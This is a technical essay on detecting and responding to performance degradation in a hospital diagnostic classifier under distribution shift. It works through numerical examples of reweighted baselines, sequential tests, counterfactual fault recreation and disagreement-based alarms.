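T is a trust weight between 0 and 1 that depends on a deviation score, which measures how far a case lies from the training data. By default, the score is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance from the centre of the data and accounts for their spread. A small neural network converts the score into T. Its weights are all positive, so T never increases as the score rises, and T approaches 0 as the score grows without limit.

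The developer trains the network on ordinary validation data and doesn't need shifted examples. This works because some validation cases are more unusual than others. If the model's predictions are worse for the more unusual cases, the network learns to reduce T as the deviation score rises. Far outside the validation data, T is extrapolated from this pattern, although the method guarantees the direction in which it changes.

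Suppose the diagnostic classifier gives a child a 95% probability of having a disease, but its developer trained it only on adults. The fallback is the disease's overall frequency, 20%, and the trust weight is 0.25. The mixed prediction is

0.25 × 95% + 0.75 × 20% ≈ 39%.

A doctor who sees 39% is more likely to order another test than one who sees 95%. (For classification, the actual method mixes the scores behind the probabilities, but the effect is similar.) The lower probability also reduces the penalty when the model is wrong. If the child is healthy, the logarithmic loss falls from 3.0 to 0.49, but if the child has the disease, it rises from 0.05 to 0.95.

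Ziomek and colleagues tested the method on tabular data, images and text. They report that it remained competitive on familiar data. Under shift, it gave the true outcomes higher probability in regression tasks and produced better-calibrated probabilities in classification tasks. The system expresses uncertainty better, but it may not make fewer wrong diagnoses. If the hospital diagnoses the disease whenever the probability exceeds 50%, the child's diagnosis changes from ill to healthy, which could be a correction or a new error.

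The fallback has to be sensible. For numerical predictions, the default is a normal distribution with the average and spread of the model's predictions on the training data. In a one-input example, the ordinary model continued its trend outside the training range with high confidence, while the mixed prediction returned to the average. But the true spread shrank outside that range, and the default fallback kept it constant. The method matched the truth only when the fallback was the true distribution, which a hospital could not supply for patients it knows nothing about.

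TrustMix uses neither baseline, because it reacts to each case's inputs rather than to measured risk. It would probably do little in event A, where the additional complex patients resemble those in the training data. It might also fail to respond to event B. A fault that fills a field with impossible values could raise the deviation score, but one that produces ordinary-looking values would not. To detect the second kind of fault, the hospital still needs labelled cases and an alarm line.

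### Measuring graceful degradation

A small decline in performance is not enough to show that a system degrades gracefully, because a model that already performs poorly has little room to get worse. A classifier that guesses at random whether a patient has a disease is wrong half the time on any mix of patients, so its performance doesn't decline when the mix changes.

Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *ControlledShifts*, address this problem in a benchmark for models that predict how road users will move. They give each model a quality score, which compares its errors with those of a naive model, and a stability score, which compares its errors with those it makes when there is no deliberate shift. For each measure of error, both scores use the same formula:

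score = √(reference error / model's error on familiar data × reference error / model's error on shifted data)

A score above 1 means that the model does better than the reference. The researchers average the scores over several measures of error.

The formula gives the scores below for the hospital, where complex cases make up 20% of the familiar mix and 40% of the shifted one. Quality is measured against the existing score, and stability against each model's own validation risk.

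| Model | Risk at 20% complex | Risk at 40% complex | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic classifier | 10% | 15% | 1.40 | 0.82 |
| Rival | 12% | 12% | 1.43 | 1.00 |
| Existing score | 13.2% | 22.4% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% | 0.34 | 1.00 |

Ranked by stability alone, random guessing would tie with the rival and beat the classifier. Quality scores separate random guessing from the rival. They also put the classifier and the rival almost level, because they give equal weight to the familiar mix, where the classifier does better, and the shifted mix, where the rival does better.

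The same pattern appears in the driving data. In one of the benchmark's tests, the researchers held out the scenes with the largest number of irrelevant road users and removed those road users, which ideally shouldn't affect the predictions. The naive model, which sees neither the map nor other road users, had a stability of 0.954, while a model called AutoBot had 0.824. But AutoBot's quality score was 2.463, against 1.000 for the naive model. The distance between the true end point and the closest of six predicted ones rose by 27% for AutoBot, from 2.6 to 3.3 metres. The naive model's error rose by only 12%, but it was much larger to begin with, going from 11.4 to 12.8 metres.

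Averaging over several measures can hide a decline, though. In the same test, the shift raised the end-point error of the largest model, MTR, by 21% and its rate of missed predictions by 26%. Its rate of predicted collisions fell by 39%, probably because the altered scenes contained fewer road users to collide with. This offset the other changes and left MTR with a stability of 0.991, which would suggest that the shift hardly affected it. A hospital that averaged missed diagnoses with false alarms could make the same mistake if a shift reduced one and increased the other.

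Two measurements also can't show whether performance declines steadily or suddenly between them. Ghosh and colleagues instead tested their agents at six sizes of shift and found that robustly trained agents began to outperform ordinarily trained ones at a shift of about 0.1. A hospital could similarly plot its classifier's risk against the share of complex cases, with the risk of the available alternatives on the same chart.

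### Comparing the two baselines on one system

None of these studies compares nominal and worst-case baselines on the same monitored system. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that robust training and cautious fallbacks can soften a decline in performance in games, simulations and benchmarks. It doesn't show that a worst-case baseline leads anyone to adopt these methods, or that a monitor with a worst-case alarm threshold produces fewer errors.

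A calculation for the diagnostic classifier suggests how such a comparison might turn out. Suppose the hospital responds to an alarm by switching all patients to a fallback that the fault in event B doesn't affect. The table shows the risk in each event for two possible fallbacks.

| Event | Keep the classifier | Switch to the existing score | Switch to the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: more complex cases | 14% | 20.6% | 12% |
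| B: fault affecting routine cases | 14% | 13.2% | 12% |

Only the nominal line triggers the switch, and it does so in both events once enough labelled cases have arrived. If the fallback is the existing score, switching adds 66 wrong diagnoses per 1,000 patients in event A and prevents 8 in event B, so the worst-case line is better unless event B is more than eight times as common as event A. If the fallback is the rival, switching prevents 20 wrong diagnoses per 1,000 patients in each event, so the nominal line is better.

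The worst-case baseline helps in the first case because it stops the hospital from replacing a model that is still better than the alternative. A fair comparison of the two baselines would use the same fallback for both and count wrong diagnoses from the start of each event, including those before any alarm.

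## Baselines that lie between nominal and worst case

Neither fixed alarm line distinguishes the fault in event B from the additional complex cases in event A. To get an alarm only for the fault, the hospital needs a baseline that adjusts to the patients who arrive. The mix-adjusted baseline is the risk expected for those patients based on the validation data. Robust satisficing also permits more risk as the data shift, but its allowance depends only on how far they have shifted, so it grows even when the new patients are easier to diagnose.

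### Reweighting the validation patients

The baseline comes from the earlier reweighting formula, with the current patients as the shifted distribution. Each validation patient's weight is the share of such patients among current patients divided by their share in the validation set.

In event A, complex cases rise from 20% to 36%, so each complex patient gets a weight of 1.8 and each routine patient a weight of 0.8. The baseline is

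0.8 × 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 1.8 × 30% = 14%.

The observed risk is also 14%, so the gap is zero and no alarm is due. In event B the mix has not changed, so every weight is 1 and the baseline stays at 10%. The gap is 4 points, twice the hospital's tolerance.

The adjustment can also reveal a fault that neither fixed baseline would reveal. In an earlier example, the error rate rose to 7.5% on routine patients and happened to fall to 11% on complex cases, so the overall risk stayed at about 10%. The mix-adjusted baseline for this patient population is 7.75%. The overall risk is 2.2 points above that, which warrants an alarm.

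When the model has many inputs, the hospital can't count patients of each type. It can instead train a second classifier to tell current patients from validation patients and use the predicted odds as weights. With equal numbers of patients from both periods, 36 of every 56 complex patients in event A are current, so the odds are 36 to 20, which gives the weight of 1.8.

The adjustment only needs to account for variables associated with the model's errors, such as patient type here. *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift* (2022) calls these "prediction error modifiers". It also warns that weighting uses the data inefficiently even when the weights are right. An alternative is to estimate the expected loss for each kind of patient, as in the worst-case estimates, and average it over the current patients.

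### Large weights

Weighting makes the baseline unreliable when a kind of patient was rare in validation and has become common. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 validation patients had a certain condition and that 10% of current patients have it. Each of the 5 gets a weight of 20, so a single misdiagnosis among them adds 2 points to the baseline, which is the whole tolerance. Capping the weights at 5 would reduce that to about half a point, but the group would then count as less than 3% of current patients.

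*A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes a gentler remedy, which is to raise every weight to a power between 0 and 1. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (Zhang, Xie and Zhang, 2026) averages models fitted with different powers instead of choosing one. Both papers are about fitting models, but the same trade-off applies to a baseline. In event A, a power of 0 gives the nominal 10% and a power of 1 gives the full 14%. A power of 0.5, with the weights rescaled to average 1, gives 11.8%. That leaves a gap of 2.2 points, so the hospital gets an alarm about a change that full weighting would have explained.

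### A sequential test with adjusted expectations

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) turns reweighting into a continuous monitor. For each new labelled case, the monitor ranks the model's error among its errors on earlier cases, giving more weight to earlier cases that resemble the current ones. If only the mix of cases has changed and the weights are right, the ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1. The monitor bets against an even spread, much as the gambler in the nominal test bets against a risk of 12%, and raises an alarm once its capital has grown by a factor of 1/δ.

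A separate monitor tracks only the inputs and starts the reweighting when they shift. It also helps explain alarms from the main monitor. If only the main monitor raises an alarm, the relation between inputs and labels has probably changed. If both do, the inputs have probably shifted too far for reweighting to work.

A test on US medical-spending data introduced a harmless change in the mix of cases after 500 of 3,000. WATCH avoided the needless alarms that an unweighted version of the monitor raised. On photographs with altered brightness, WATCH raised no alarm for mild and moderate changes but did raise one at the most severe level.

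It also quickly detected changes in the relation between inputs and labels. On the medical data it needed 116 labelled cases on average, compared with 537 for the betting test by Podkopaev and Ramdas, with a false-alarm probability of 1% for both. But with versions of both methods designed for changes that start late, the averages were 102 and 111, and on bicycle-rental data the two performed almost the same. So much of the advantage seems to come from how each test treats the cases before the change.

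Two features would limit its use in the hospital. WATCH has no tolerance, so a small but lasting change eventually leads to an alarm, and so might an improvement, because the monitor bets on unusually small errors as well as large ones. Its limit on false alarms also assumes correct weights, so an alarm may only mean that the weights are poor. (The theorem behind the limit originally lacked a condition, which Prinster and colleagues have since added. They report that the practical claims still hold.)

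### When the records hide the cause

No weighting can correct for an attribute that the hospital doesn't record. If the records include neither patient type nor anything related to it, event A leaves the recorded inputs unchanged, so the baseline stays at 10%, the gap is 4 points, and event A looks the same as event B.

The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Suppose the fault in event B records one in five routine patients as complex, and the classifier then misdiagnoses 30% of them. The error rate among all routine patients is

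0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%,

exactly as in event B. But the records now show 36% complex patients with an error rate of 30%, and 64% routine patients with an error rate of 5%. These are the figures of event A. The mix-adjusted baseline rises to 14%, the gap is zero, and the monitor misses the fault.

Singh and colleagues found a real case of this kind when they applied a readmission model from an academic hospital to a hospital that serves poorer patients. Accuracy fell by 15.4% in a subgroup that made up 41.8% of the new patients, and a shift in the inputs seemed to explain the drop. Their analysis pointed to the recorded number of emergency visits. After they corrected how the software extracted that number, the input shift no longer led to a significant drop in accuracy.

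Without current labels, the hospital can't calculate a gap. It can only use the mix-adjusted baseline to estimate the current risk, and in the original event B that estimate would be 10% when the true risk is 14%. Dolin and colleagues make the same point about tests for covariate shift, which assume that the relation between inputs and labels has not changed.

Better estimators have the same limitation. Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, estimate performance from the model's own confidence scores. Kivimäki reports in a talk of the same title (2025) that their method gave the best estimates of all those tested on more than 900 combinations of census dataset and model. Kivimäki also states that the method has no guarantee if the relation between inputs and labels changes, or if current cases fall outside the range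 of the validation data. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, goes further, stating that the usual performance measures often cannot be estimated without labels.

### Recreating faults on old patients

Counterfactual model testing, the method that Leest and colleagues proposed in 2026, addresses the disguised fault by using information about the data pipeline. It has four steps:

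1. Compare the pipeline's logs between a labelled reference period and now. They may show that a join failed, that a table is out of date or that a lookup has changed.
2. Recreate each fault on the reference cases. If 60% of ages are now missing, for instance, delete ages at that rate and fill them in as the pipeline does.
3. Reweight the reference cases to match the current population, using only variables that the faults didn't affect.
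4. Run the model on the altered cases and compare its predictions with the known labels.

Repeating the last step without one of the faults estimates how much a repair would improve performance.

In the disguised version of event B, the logs might show that the lookup for patient type had changed. The hospital would then reproduce the fault by recording a fifth of the routine validation patients as complex, run the classifier and find an error rate of 14%. The rate is 10% without the fault, so repairing the lookup would lower it by 4 points. In event A, the logs show no fault and reweighting accounts for the whole 14%, so there is nothing to repair. The hospital could tell the events apart before any new labels arrived, provided that the logs cover the lookup.

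The method was tested by adding faults to real datasets in which the population was also changing. The comparison methods were reweighting on all inputs and optimal transport, which assumes that a shift altered the recorded values but not the outcomes. The table shows the average error in estimated accuracy, in percentage points, when the fault was missing data.

| Method | Twelve benchmark datasets | Subscriber loss | Loan default |
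|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no change | 3.4 | 13.5 | 6.7 |
| Reweight on all inputs | 2.6 | 4.9 | 1.8 |
| Optimal transport | 5.8 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| Recreate the faults only | 2.7 | 12.3 | 5.6 |
| Recreate the faults and reweight | 1.7 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

The combined method had the smallest error in all three columns and in most of the other comparisons, but for loan default measured by F1 score, assuming no change was slightly better (2.9 against 3.4). The combined method's errors are also large for the hospital's purpose, because an estimate that is wrong by 1.5 to 3 points on average can't reliably show whether the classifier has crossed a threshold only 2 points above its baseline.

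These results assume that the operator has identified every fault. In a separate experiment with four faults at once, the errors shrank as the operator identified more of the faults. Real incidents may also involve longer processing chains than these tests did.

A twelve-week simulation of the music-streaming service illustrates daily use. Labels took 37 days to arrive, and the researchers introduced five faults. In week 6, the most visible fault was a failed join that affected many users, but repairing it would have gained little. A changed payment lookup mattered more and was the better one to repair first. In week 8, the method missed a sharp fall in performance. The rate at which subscribers left had nearly doubled in a week, for reasons that neither the logs nor the weights captured.

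### Watching for disagreement between models

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a method that needs neither labels nor pipeline logs. It builds on the idea that a model is more likely to be wrong where slightly different versions of it would give different answers.

The developer trains the model with a final layer that represents a range of plausible versions of the model. For a batch of patients, D3M draws many versions, counts how often each one disagrees with the main model, and keeps the highest rate. It first does this for many batches of validation inputs, and the resulting rates, rather than a level of risk, form the baseline. In deployment, D3M raises an alarm when the highest rate for a new batch is above, say, 95% of the baseline rates.

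The hospital data came from general internal medicine wards, and the task was to predict death within 14 days. In one test, the researchers trained the model on data from before 2018 and applied it to later half-year periods. Performance barely fell, and D3M raised few alarms compared with the other methods. In another test, they trained the model on adults aged 18 to 52 and applied it to data that included patients of other ages. Performance dropped clearly as the share of these patients grew, and D3M detected the change about as well as the best alternatives.

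The test over time is more informative, because every method detected the age shift, including those that react to any change in the data. But it covers only one harmless shift on one task, and results elsewhere were less consistent. The table gives the share of harmful shifts that D3M detected in heart disease data from different hospitals, with the standard deviation over ten runs. It also gives the results for tissue slides.

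| Patients or slides per batch | Heart disease | Tissue slides |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% ± 19 | 89% ± 20 |
| 20 | 25% ± 28 | 93% ± 5 |
| 50 | 69% ± 33 | 99% ± 2 |

A simpler test, which trains a classifier to distinguish old data from new, detected shift 98% of the time with 50 heart patients. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their own method is noisier than the alternatives and needs careful tuning.

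For the diagnostic classifier, D3M could raise an alarm over the change in case mix in event A but miss the fault in event B. Suppose its versions disagree on 5% of routine patients and 25% of complex ones. Average disagreement is then 9% in validation and 12.2% in event A, which might be enough for an alarm. That alarm would be correct by D3M's own standard, since performance has fallen, but it wouldn't help the hospital distinguish changes in case mix from faults. In event B, a fault that produces ordinary-looking values might not increase disagreement at all.

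### Alarms when a better decision exists

Unlike these methods, the decision-based test by Zheng and colleagues accounts for what the hospital could do instead, by comparing the deployed decision with the best available one.

Their stock-allocation experiment shows how this differs from tracking risk. A shop divides its shelf space between clothing, footwear and accessories, and pictures of products represent the demand. A harmless shift changed the pictures within each group but not the demand for the groups. A harmful shift changed the best allocation but hardly affected the cost of the existing allocation. The table shows how often each test raised an alarm in 50 runs with a strong shift.

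| Test | Harmless shift | Harmful shift |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-based test | 6% | 68% |
| Any change in the pictures | 100% | 66% |
| Change in risk | 6% | 4% |

The risk test ignored the harmless shift as well as the decision-based test did. It was weak at detecting the harmful shift, where costs stayed level although a better allocation had become available. Similarly, a nominal alarm line would not trigger if a much better classifier came on the market.

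Another example is Atlanta's police zones, which the city set in 2011 and replaced in March 2019. With a tolerance of 20%, the test first raised an alarm in June 2016. A test for any change exceeded its threshold at every check. The new zones reduced workload imbalance by 43%, which supports the claim that a better plan existed. However, this is a single case examined in hindsight, and the date of the alarm depends on the tolerance.

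More data can't always resolve the question, because the method infers the decision-maker's priorities from the original decision, and that decision may be consistent with several different priorities. For example, a classifier that misses few cases of disease but raises many false alarms could be the best choice if a missed case is ten times as bad as a false alarm, but a poor one if they are equally bad. If the possible priorities lead to different conclusions, the hospital has to state which it holds.

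The test can also be slow. Suppose the hospital runs the rival in the background during event A, with a tolerance of 1 point and a 5% significance level for a single test. The true gap is 2 points. If the two models make their mistakes independently within each patient group, the hospital needs about 6,100 labelled patients for a 50% chance of an alarm.

### Two lines and a gap test

The hospital can also combine baselines and attach a different response to each. In the design below, it investigates when the risk exceeds 12% and restricts use when the risk exceeds 15%. It separately tests whether the risk is more than 2 points above the mix-adjusted baseline. The table shows which alarms should go off once enough labels have arrived.

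| Situation | Risk | Mix-adjusted baseline | 12% line: investigate | 15% line: restrict | Gap test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event A | 14% | 14% | alarm | – | – |
| Event B | 14% | 10% | alarm | – | alarm |
| Event B, recorded as a change in mix | 14% | 14% | alarm | – | – |
| Event B's fault with 40% complex cases | 18% | 15% | alarm | alarm | alarm |
| Smaller fault with 11% complex cases | 10% | 7.75% | – | – | alarm |
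| No fault, 50% complex cases | 17.5% | 17.5% | alarm | alarm | – |

The 12% line catches both events, the 15% line catches neither, and the gap test catches only event B. An alarm from the 12% line alone suggests a change in the mix, so the hospital can start by checking its referral figures. If the gap test also raises an alarm, the pipeline is the better place to start. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) proposes a similar sequence of checks for credit scoring, to distinguish a change in the borrower population from a change in how borrowers' characteristics relate to default.

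The disguised fault is the reason to keep the 12% line alongside the gap test. Suppose doctors investigate by reviewing 200 recent cases. Because of the fault, 16% of all patients are recorded as the wrong type, so about 32 of the 200 charts would show this error.

In event A, those 200 reviews find no fault, but they are still little work compared with restricting use at 12%. If restriction means the doctor's reviews of complex cases from the earlier example, it would require 3,600 reviews per 10,000 patients in event A and 2,000 in event B. Avoiding restriction has a drawback, because the doctor's reviews also prevent wrong diagnoses. In event B, however, they would prevent 300 wrong diagnoses and leave the fault in place, while repairing it would prevent 400.

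Restriction makes more sense when the risk is 18%. The same reviews would bring it down to

0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 15% = 12%,

at a cost of 400 reviews per 1,000 patients. Switching to the existing score would be a mistake here, since its error rate at that mix is 22.4%.

### Dividing the false-alarm probability

Each additional test adds another chance of a false alarm. If the hospital wants a total δ of 5%, the simplest solution is to split it equally among the three tests. The minimum average number of labelled patients needed to detect a 14% risk against the 12% line then rises from about 1,650 to about 2,260, by the earlier delay formula.

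The two fixed lines can share one allowance if the hospital restricts use only after an alarm at 12%. Suppose the true risk is steady. If it is 12% or less, a false restriction can only follow a false alarm at 12%, so the allowance for that line covers both. If it is between 12% and 15%, the alarm at 12% is correct and only the restriction can be false. The hospital can therefore allow 2.5% for the two lines together and 2.5% for the gap test. The minimum is then about 2,040 patients, and all three tests can use the same labels.

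This calculation treats 12% and 15% as fixed limits, but the gap test's limit varies because its baseline is an estimate that changes with the mix. With 1,000 validation patients, the baseline's standard error is 0.9 points at the original mix and 1.3 points in event A, where more of the estimate depends on the 200 complex patients. At a one-sided 2.5% level, this error alone adds about 2.5 points to the tolerance in event A, compared with about 0.8 points if there are 10,000 validation patients.
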